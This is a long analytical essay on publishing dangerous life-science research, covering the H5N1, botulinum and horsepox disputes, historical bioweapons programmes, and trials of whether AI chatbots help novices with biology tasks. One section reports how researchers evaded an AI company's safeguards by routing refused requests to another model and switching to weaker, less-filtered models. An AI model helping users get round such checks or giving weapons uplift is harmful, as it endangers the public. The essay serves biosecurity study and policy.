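The US government accepted the board's new advice on 20 April 2012, but Fouchier still could not publish. The Dutch government had decided that sending his manuscript outside the European Union was an export of sensitive technology, which required a licence under EU rules against the spread of weapons. The first version had gone to an American journal and advisory board months earlier. Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. A ministry spokeswoman said that sending the paper without one could be punished with up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

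Henk Bleker, the minister responsible, told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the licence requirement was a correct application of the rules, not a ban on publication. Many scientists called it censorship. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology (ESV, 2015) blames the licence for the gap, but *Science* took another eight weeks to publish Fouchier's paper after he received it, so the licence probably explains only part of the delay.

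The Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether the government could require a licence. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. A district court in Haarlem rejected both claims in September 2013. It held that the work was not basic research because making the virus spread through the air was a practical goal. It also found that the study went beyond published methods, and treated its acceptance by *Science* as evidence that it was new. By this reasoning, presenting a result to a journal as important can weaken a researcher's claim to a regulator that it was already public.

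The case ended in mid-2015 without a decision on whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence. The appeal court in Amsterdam said that Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no harm for a court to remedy. It dismissed the appeal and set aside the lower court's ruling, holding that the lower court should never have considered the case. The Dutch government treated the outcome as support for its position, although the appeal court had set aside the only ruling in its favour.

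In *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015), Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity policy at the Dutch academy of sciences, discussed what this meant for other researchers. He said the common view was that scientists still had to ask for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. He also found it odd that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, though readers all over the world could have it within minutes. No one had required a licence for the talk in Malta where Fouchier first announced his results.

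Van der Bruggen thought the discussion should have started when the research was funded. Fouchier's laboratory had complied with many safety rules, and he had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. The rules covered how the experiment was conducted, but the dispute was about communicating its result. The Dutch academy proposed an independent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project, but the government rejected the idea in 2014 because it thought its own offices had enough expertise.

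In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to pause work that made H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. Attention then shifted from terrorists to accidents. After a series of safety failures at US government laboratories in 2014, the White House suspended funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and two other viruses. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces a line of US policies back to the H5N1 dispute. President Trump revoked the latest of these policies in 2025.

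### Botulinum toxin, 2013

Scientists in California found what seemed to be an eighth type of botulinum toxin in bacteria from a patient with botulism, a paralysing illness. They reported that the antitoxins doctors use against the seven known types did not work on it.

The researchers were the first to worry that the toxin's genetic sequence would help someone obtain a poison for which there was no treatment. They asked the journal to let them publish without putting the sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed, citing the lack of an antitoxin. Doctors and health officials could therefore learn that the toxin existed, while the most sensitive information stayed private and could still be released later. Given what the researchers and the journal believed at the time, this was a reasonable decision.

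But scientists also needed the sequence to develop an antitoxin, so the reason for withholding it was also a reason to share it. Lewis and colleagues observe that withholding it severely limited the number of research groups that could work on a treatment. It also limited who could check the discovery. Any competent laboratory could have used the sequence to see how much the toxin differed from the known types, but without it, other scientists depended on the discoverers to send them the bacteria.

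When other laboratories received the bacteria, their results contradicted both parts of the original claim. The sequence was less distinctive than the first reports had suggested, and an existing antitoxin worked. They published these findings in 2015, about two years after the alarm. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from withholding the sequence, because testing antitoxins takes time and strict rules apply to shipping dangerous bacteria. But if the sequence had been published with the first reports, other laboratories could at least have started comparing it with known sequences that day.

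In a commentary on the new results, Paul Keim, who had chaired the advisory board during the H5N1 dispute, wrote that scientists have a duty both to limit potential harm and to let others counter it. He said it was unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Outsiders might suspect the discoverers of such motives, since withholding data for safety also keeps it from rivals, but the published facts do not show that the discoverers had them.

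Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure may have been better. They judge that the worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and an attacker would have needed considerable skill to use the sequence. Sharing it confidentially with a few laboratories would have allowed an early check at little risk. The researchers had kept a dangerous detail from the public, as the advisory board had wanted to do with bird flu, but again nobody had a ready way to pass it to the people who needed it.

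### Horsepox, 2018

A team at a Canadian university used synthetic DNA to build the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that no longer seems to exist in nature. The team worked with a drug company that hoped to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the same general approach would make it easier to recreate smallpox. They also doubted that the vaccine was worth the risk, because a safer one than the traditional kind already existed.

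Defenders of the horsepox work could point out that American scientists had already shown that a virus could be built when they made poliovirus in 2002, and that *Science* had published their paper. As Enemark recounts, a member of the US Congress accused the journal of printing a blueprint for terrorists, and its editor answered that ignoring unpleasant realities had never been a good approach to science or policy. Critics of the horsepox work could reasonably answer that showing something is possible for one virus does not show that it is possible for a much larger one, and that smallpox is far more dangerous than polio now that few people are vaccinated against smallpox.

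A journal published the paper in full in January 2018, after its committee on dual-use research approved it. Two other journals had reportedly rejected it. If they did so for security reasons, this was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since a rejected paper needs only one other journal to accept it. But journals usually reject papers for ordinary reasons, so the rejections are weak evidence of security concerns. The team had already described its success to a World Health Organization committee in 2016, and the press had reported it in 2017, so the journal could have withheld only the details.

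*A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a policy commentary from 2018, defends publication on two grounds, the first being that the synthesis paper was not a recipe for smallpox. It argues that the paper would probably help only people with experience, because methods sections usually describe the work only in outline and much of the information was already in the literature. But some experienced people fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, where publication helps most. How much the paper added to the risk depends on how many of them want to cause harm, which the commentary's argument cannot establish.

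The other argument for publishing is that withholding research can do harm. Scientists who keep their research private can lose the US exemption from export controls, and may then need a licence even to discuss the work with foreign colleagues. Other governments might suspect that a country with secret work on such viruses was breaking the treaty that bans biological weapons. According to the commentary, export controls on the H5N1 results would have kept them from health officials abroad. This harm is real, but it results from the rules, and a government could reduce it by licensing selected recipients in advance. Enemark proposed such a permit after the Dutch dispute, under which every member of the treaty would receive the list of recipients.

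The company went on to develop a candidate vaccine from the virus. As with the bird flu papers, critics and the researchers still disagreed after publication about whether the experiment had been worth doing.

### What case studies can and cannot show

In each of these cases, the decision about what to release came after the experiment, when the authors wanted to publish and colleagues often knew the result. Imperiale and Relman (2017), in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, found that scientists and officials had handled the mousepox, bird flu and botulinum papers ad hoc. The United States officially offered only two choices, open publication or classification, and classification hardly suits work that an international team has done in an open university. The Dutch government was similarly limited to granting or refusing a licence.

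The cases also show that secrecy can do harm. The botulinum dispute is the best evidence, because later tests checked the original claim and showed that a false alarm had lasted longer than necessary. The benefits of openness are harder to measure. Supporters of the bird flu papers expected better surveillance, for example, but measuring the papers' effect would require knowing what health officials would have done without them.

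No public evidence links any of the four disputes to an attack, but this is very weak evidence about the risk. Suppose each such paper adds a 1 per cent chance of a mass-casualty attack, which is another invented number. That would be a terrible risk, a hundred times the one in the previous section's example, yet the chance of seeing no attack after four papers would still be about 96 per cent. Seeing no attack is therefore almost as likely if the papers are very dangerous as if they are harmless. The papers may also have been misused without public knowledge, since a person who tried to use one and failed would have every reason to hide it, and a state programme would be secret from the start.

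Attacks prevented by withholding information are just as hard to count. Nobody is known to have misused the botulinum sequence while it was private, but perhaps nobody would have misused it if it had been public. Investigators who catch a would-be attacker can sometimes find out what that person had read, but they cannot identify people who gave up, or never started, because a detail was missing.

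The choice of cases is also a problem, because these papers are famous for being disputed, and quiet decisions leave much less of a record. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* treats H5N1 as an exceptional case. In 2005 the same advisory board reviewed two papers on the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic and recommended publishing them openly, but that decision gets much less attention. Decisions not to publish are even harder to find. After the mousepox paper, stories circulated about researchers who had obtained a surprising and possibly dangerous result, thrown out their virus stocks and never published. If the stories are true, those researchers may have prevented more harm than any review board or destroyed something useful for no reason, but nobody can study their decisions to find out which.

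## What people seeking biological weapons have taken from open sources

Nobody knows whether an attacker ever used the disputed papers. Historians of biological weapons can instead start with people who wanted such weapons and look for signs of what they had read or heard.

Public information could have persuaded these people that biological weapons were worth having, or it could have helped them make and use the weapons. A politician's speech can persuade without mentioning any technique, and a journal can help a programme whose leaders decided years earlier to seek the weapons.

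There are few cases to examine. Carus (2018), a retired professor at the US National Defense University, counts around two dozen countries in the presentation *Biological Weapons* that probably had a programme in the past century. Most of these programmes were small, short-lived and unsophisticated. Carus found relatively little sign of terrorist interest, and few groups that meant to cause mass casualties.

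### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol, which governments signed in June 1925, banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the treaty did not in itself restrict acquiring or stockpiling them. A suspicious officer could therefore suppose that other countries might still keep such weapons.

The evidence that the Protocol prompted Japan's programme is weaker than Lewis and colleagues suggest. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, draws on thirty years of research but writes only that "it is said" that the signing first convinced the programme's founder, the army doctor Ishii Shiro, that Japan needed biological weapons.

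The Protocol may well have given Ishii the idea. The dates fit, since he had come to see biological warfare as the weapon of the future by 1926, according to the historian Sheldon Harris in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*. But Harris also describes Ishii as an ultranationalist who wanted to advance his country and his own career, and who won the support of a former army surgeon general and several other powerful officers. Ishii might have found another reason to pursue biological weapons, and there is little to show that Japan would have had no programme without the Protocol.

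Ishii spent two years visiting research facilities in America and Europe before the army set up his laboratory in 1932. This was a form of openness, but visitors, unlike readers, can also learn by watching and asking questions.

After that the programme relied mainly on staff, money and experiments on prisoners, which no library could supply. By the end of 1939, Ishii's network had 10,045 staff, including researchers from Japan's leading universities. Harris puts annual spending at about $90 million in 1998 prices. Records document 850 prisoners killed in experiments up to July 1943, and specialists widely accept a figure of 3,000 deaths at the main site by the end of the war. American authorities later gave the scientists immunity from prosecution in exchange for their findings, which suggests the Americans thought they could not get the same information from published work.

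Even with these resources, the weapons disappointed the army. The deadliest of a series of attacks on Chinese cities killed 106 people in Ningbo in 1940, and Tsuneishi judges it a military failure given the risks the bomber crews took. In 1941 Ishii admitted to a superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". A captured Japanese medic said that the attacks in a larger campaign in 1942 caused more than 10,000 casualties among Japan's own troops.

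Even so, almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese people, mostly civilians, who died in the programme's operations, according to *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017).

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union and the United States had the largest and most advanced biological weapons programmes in history. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet government signed the 1972 treaty banning them but kept its programme going for more than 15 years after the treaty took effect.

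*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes how Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, hid its purpose. It employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, said that some learned the truth only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

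Scientists in the Soviet programme who thought of themselves as ordinary scientists presumably read foreign journals, as their colleagues elsewhere did, so open publication probably gave the programme practical help. It is hard to say how much, because a paper that saved them six months would leave little trace in the record.

The Soviet Union had open-air test sites for biological weapons by the 1930s, long before anyone could alter a microbe's genes in a laboratory, so recent science did not start its biological weapons programme. Later publications could have changed what its scientists tried to do, but the state had already decided that it wanted the weapons.

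### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to cause mass casualties with biological weapons. Access to published literature through public libraries was not enough for the group to succeed, even though it had money and members with scientific training.

Aum's failure does not show whether published work was useful to the group. The literature might have taken its members part of the way, misled them, or made no difference. The case is also weak evidence on whether publications inspire people to seek biological weapons, because Aum's leader preached that the world was about to end, and that belief is a sufficient motive on its own.

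The case for inspiration is stronger with al-Qaeda. Lewis and colleagues say that American concern about bioterrorism prompted the group's programme, citing Lawrence Wright's 2002 *New Yorker* profile of Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. In a 1999 memo, Zawahiri said that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make.

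Zawahiri's memo is much better evidence than the story about Ishii, because he helped make the decision and was writing privately at the time. It is still one man's account, written to persuade a colleague, and he may have liked the irony of turning the enemy's fears against them. The memo also concerns what drew his attention to these weapons rather than techniques for making them. A committee that reviewed scientific papers for dangerous methods would not have seen the official statements that caught his interest.

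Al-Qaeda was interested in mass casualties, but Carus describes its work in Afghanistan as "initial research efforts only". The American warnings therefore seem to have given the group the intention to carry out a biological attack but not the means. They also persuaded governments to prepare for one, which should count in their favor.

Attackers can also learn from their jobs. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 to a scientist at an army laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker did not need public sources, because he already had years of training and access to a laboratory.

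### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

These failures are central to a dispute about whether a person can turn published instructions into a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study past weapons programmes, argue that the main barriers are a lack of skills, teams and organisation. A programme needs people with different expertise to work together for a long time, and secrecy makes this harder because members cannot freely consult outsiders or even one another.

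Lewis and colleagues, citing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), accept that unpublished laboratory know-how may be an important barrier, but they warn that it may not last as science becomes more accessible. Japan's programme and Aum's failure partly support the idea that know-how is a barrier. Ishii had thousands of staff and almost complete freedom from legal and ethical limits, yet Japan's weapons did not do what he expected.

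The weakness of this historical evidence is that the programmes differed in many ways at once. A group may fail because it lacks skills, or because its leaders are impatient or its members quarrel, and nobody can rerun the programme with better managers to see whether it would have succeeded. States also usually wanted weapons that an army could rely on. A small group might be satisfied with much less, so the obstacles that stopped state programmes may not all apply to it.

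In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Part of their evidence is the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work and built a bomb. From this case and past efforts to write down laboratory procedures, they identify what a technical project needs to succeed and argue that an AI model can put it into words.

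They then discussed a biological test case with three AI models from 2024 and judged the models' instructions and guidance accurate. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person working alone can master difficult technical work. But he made explosives, not a living organism, and Brent and McKelvey chose him because he had succeeded. People who tried something similar and gave up are much less likely to become case studies. The conversations tested whether the models could give good advice, not whether a beginner could follow it, and two experts are better than a beginner at asking the right questions and noticing a bad answer. But newer models are far more capable than the three Brent and McKelvey tested, so the advice available today is probably better.

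Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue instead, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from simple manual skills to expert judgement, which makes several barriers of different heights look like a single very high one. They and their four co-authors work at SecureBio, which tries to prevent biological catastrophes, and together have about 60 years of laboratory experience.

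Some argue that a beginner can become competent at basic laboratory work within weeks, because good training materials are easy to find and many procedures work despite mistakes. They cite the number of people who have learned it. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year take part in an international competition to engineer biological systems. Some teenagers have done genetic experiments at home.

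Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, since it can take years and a good mentor to acquire, but they doubt that every dangerous project requires it. This is the main point in dispute, and their figures do not resolve it. Students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who notice their mistakes, and they do not need to hide their work. Their success shows that people can learn the basic skills, but it does not show that those skills are enough to make a weapon.

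If so many graduates have the necessary skills and attacks are so rare, then either almost none of the graduates want to hurt anyone, or the skills are not enough. Both are probably partly true, but the rarity of attacks is not enough to determine how much each one explains. The most direct evidence would be a full account of what the easiest dangerous project requires, but neither side of the debate can publish one, because it would itself be a serious information hazard.

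The height of the other barriers matters a great deal for decisions about publication. In the earlier example of a five-step project, a publication that made one step certain hardly helped an amateur who had a 10 per cent chance at each. If the chance at each step is 80 per cent, the same publication raises the chance of completing all five from about 33 per cent to 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who think the other barriers are low worry more about each new paper.

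### Five biology cases among Claude users

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The company said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic could see what the researchers asked for and what they received, whereas historians usually have to reconstruct what a researcher read from files and interviews, often decades later.

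The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The service's developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit material from the same virus research.

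In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked the riskiest biology on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Claude helped with the scientific literature, study design, data analysis and writing up the research. Anthropic judged this help to be limited and mostly clerical.

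The third researcher used a much stronger model to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, and the filters did not stop the request. The project's stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus in the family that includes smallpox, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus stronger.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher, with state support, was looking for new painkillers and other medicines, though some of the molecules studied could also paralyse. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through by design, because they were meant to keep beginners away from known weapons.

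Anthropic investigated five concerning chats and then banned the accounts, but in at least three of the cases the researchers had already received substantial help. Céline Gounder, a physician, oversimplifies this in the newsletter article *Anthropic report* (2026), which says that Anthropic "blocked five concerning chats".

Anthropic writes of the researchers, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It did not name them, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat due to Claude.

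Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, said it was impossible to tell whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. There are good medical reasons to study the viruses, since they already circulate in parts of the world. A military institute may also want to protect its own troops, as American military researchers do. To judge, Koblentz would want to know what the researchers had published, who funded them, what their institutions were connected to, and whether there was other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme.

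The efforts to get round Anthropic's controls are more suspicious, but they also have an innocent explanation. Koblentz said the users may have wanted secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or may have wanted the best tools. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the users could be legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as colleagues in countries where Claude is available.

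Even a complete record of a scientist's conversations might not show whether they were working on a weapons programme. At Biopreparat, most researchers would have said truthfully that they were doing basic or defensive work. An AI company that read every word they wrote would have found nothing to contradict them, because the people who assigned their tasks held the evidence of a weapons programme.

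The five cases are also unusual because Anthropic chose its most notable examples. Outsiders cannot read the conversations to check its judgement. Its broader search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company also has an interest in the conclusions, because it argues that verified users should have access to advanced biological help that it withholds from others.

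The cases show that trained scientists find this kind of help useful enough to break the rules for it. Much of the help was finding, combining and writing up information, which a review article or newsletter can also do for its readers. Because these scientists already had skills and institutional support, the cases provide little evidence about what Claude could do for a person who had neither.

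### Why the historical record is a weak guide

Aum and al-Qaeda made two of the clearest attempts by terrorists to cause mass casualties with biological weapons. Even if every such group had a 50% chance of success, the first two would both fail one time in four. There were more state programmes, but they differed too much in size and purpose for an overall success rate to mean much.

Secrecy distorts the record further. Carus notes that many state programmes came to light only after they had ended, and according to his 2017 history, officials deliberately destroyed some of the records while others remain classified. Rumours, meanwhile, add doubtful cases. Carus's earlier review of the evidence, *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (2015), found that some supposed uses of biological weapons never happened or have little evidence behind them.

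Failed weapons programmes are usually easier to study than successful ones. When a state loses a war or the police break up a group, investigators can seize documents and question the people involved, but a programme that is working well stays secret. According to the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, cited in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, several states probably still have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those programmes may be better than anyone else at learning from open sources, but outsiders know very little about what they have learned.

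The people in the older cases also worked with older tools. Ishii had to travel for two years to see what foreign laboratories were doing, and Aum's members had no chatbot to help them work out why an experiment had failed. A modern group can search millions of papers in seconds and order custom-made DNA. In 2018, several years before the first widely used chatbots appeared, Carus was concerned that amateur biology might make lone attackers more dangerous.

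## Experiments on whether access to information helps novices

Researchers can test whether information helps novices by giving volunteers harmless tasks and controlling what they read, since nobody can rerun a real weapons programme such as Aum Shinrikyo's with better information. Most recent experiments test AI chatbots. Typically, one group of people with little training in biology can use only the internet, while another can also use AI models. If the groups are otherwise alike, a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

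These experiments also bear on publication, because the group without AI can still use journal papers, textbooks, videos and forums. Its results show how much a beginner can do with public knowledge. The difference between the groups shows what an AI assistant adds by finding the relevant sources, combining them and explaining them. Review articles and newsletters offer some of the same help. A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, but it makes mistakes that a careful author would catch.

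None of the trials described here had a group with no information at all, so none measured how much the internet itself helped. A novice who succeeded with internet access may have learned from a good online video or simply from weeks of practice.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial of hands-on work. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so blocked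 answers were less likely to hold participants back.

Participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Using harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what result to achieve but not how, and trained them only in laboratory safety. Participants had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but could not ask anyone for help, even online. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

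The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 79.7% (51 of 64) |

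The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. It did better at growing cells, but that difference was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also made several such comparisons without adjusting for their number, which makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance.

Of the participants without AI, 55 per cent learned to grow cells, which may be the most interesting result for the question of open publication. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be harder, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Free videos and practice evidently replaced some of that mentoring, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This supports Jia and colleagues'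 view that beginners can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, but the low completion rate for the whole sequence supports those who think that basic skills are not enough.

### What so few successes can show

Nine people completed all three core tasks, which is too few for a precise comparison. Hong and colleagues estimate that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the data are compatible with a true rate with AI anywhere from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, says in its post *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

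The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

A moderate effect could still matter because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises a novice's chance of completing each of three independent tasks from 40 to 50 per cent. The chance of completing all three then almost doubles, from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent. A trial of this size would miss that improvement about two times in three.

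Partial progress gives some reason to think AI did help. People in the AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, and those who grew cells did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this pooled analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had chosen in advance.

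The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The five people who succeeded with the internet alone therefore did not show that they could make a dangerous virus. But the trial may also have understated what a determined person could do, because it lasted only eight weeks and prohibited study outside the sessions.

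### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

A weak effect in the laboratory could mean that text cannot teach manual skills or that the AI models gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out which. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes a planning step in the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer, where an AI model should be most useful.

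In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several alternatives at once, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more used a method that could not work. The remaining 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent when calculated from the original 56.

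Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the people with faulty plans might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have been more capable or careful than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41 per cent. Still, the reanalysis makes it hard to treat the trial as proof that tacit knowledge was the only obstacle. The team also found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Nelly Mak, a member of the team, had earlier co-written the argument against treating tacit knowledge as a single high barrier, so the interpretation fits a position she already held, although the counts come from participants' own notebooks.

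The way participants used AI was also part of the problem. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though pictures can help a model diagnose mistakes. But people who used AI more were not measurably better at growing cells, and the group's belief that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth. Telling novices to use it more might therefore not have changed much.

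### Larger gains in tests on a computer

Novices gained much more when they only had to answer questions or solve problems on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer exercises with or without AI.

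The main finding was that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure in almost the same words. But accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is about three and a half times. The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer:

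odds = chance of being right ÷ chance of being wrong

At 5 per cent accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 0.05 divided by 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18 per cent. On the same assumption, the interval runs from about 12 to 27 per cent. The benefit is therefore large even at the lower end, though novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

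One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve practical problems in virology experiments. A leading AI model had earlier outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored 5.1 per cent on this test with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI, while experts without AI had scored 22.2 per cent. Even experts score low because they get credit only if they pick out every correct statement in a list.

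The novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The test also presents problems that an expert has already noticed and described. In a laboratory, a beginner may not realise that anything is wrong until an experiment fails, and may then describe the wrong symptom. The results therefore don't show that AI made novices as capable as virologists.

The novices also scored lower with AI than AI did alone, at 25 per cent against 49 per cent on a test of laboratory techniques. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. People who said they were completely certain were right only about 45 per cent of the time with AI and 35 per cent without it, and in a laboratory such misplaced confidence can waste weeks of work.

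### When everyone had the right paper

The longest exercise, a multi-stage virology design problem with a 13-hour limit, gave a different result. Among the 15 people who attempted it, those with AI averaged 53.4 per cent and those without it averaged 58.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues' suggested explanation is that they had given every participant the published paper containing the key information, so nobody had to search for it. One participant without AI said the exercise was more manageable than others because it did not involve finding and summarising information. If this explanation is right, much of the benefit of AI in the other tests came from helping people find the right source. An article that identified that source would then provide part of the same benefit, even if it contained nothing new.

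Fifteen people are too few to establish this. The researchers also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions, and they did not give the AI models the paper that the participants had. The models may have worked from other sources, or misled people who already had a good one. A better experiment would give some novices only the internet, some the right paper, some AI, and some both the paper and AI. It could use harmless problems. It would measure the effect of pointing people to a source much more directly than any trial so far.

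### Plans that nobody carries out

Other researchers ask people to plan an attack and have experts grade the plans. This covers more of the problem than test questions do, but nobody carries out the plans, so the grades are also a kind of forecast.

An early example is a 2024 RAND trial by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 teams made plans, some using the internet alone and some using AI as well. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The reported p-value was 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64 per cent of the time. With so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It used models from the summer of 2023, so it is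 now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic found a clearer effect in 2025, when it asked novices to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues report that novices using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. However, trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants. After an earlier trial, Anthropic said that even the best plan written with its model contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail.

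Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked on AI safety at Amazon, ran a much larger trial in which people with little or no relevant study planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It produced usable results from 527 people, including 139 in the biology part. Some participants had AI from the start, some never had it, and others wrote a plan without it and revised it with AI the next day. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones AI had helped with.

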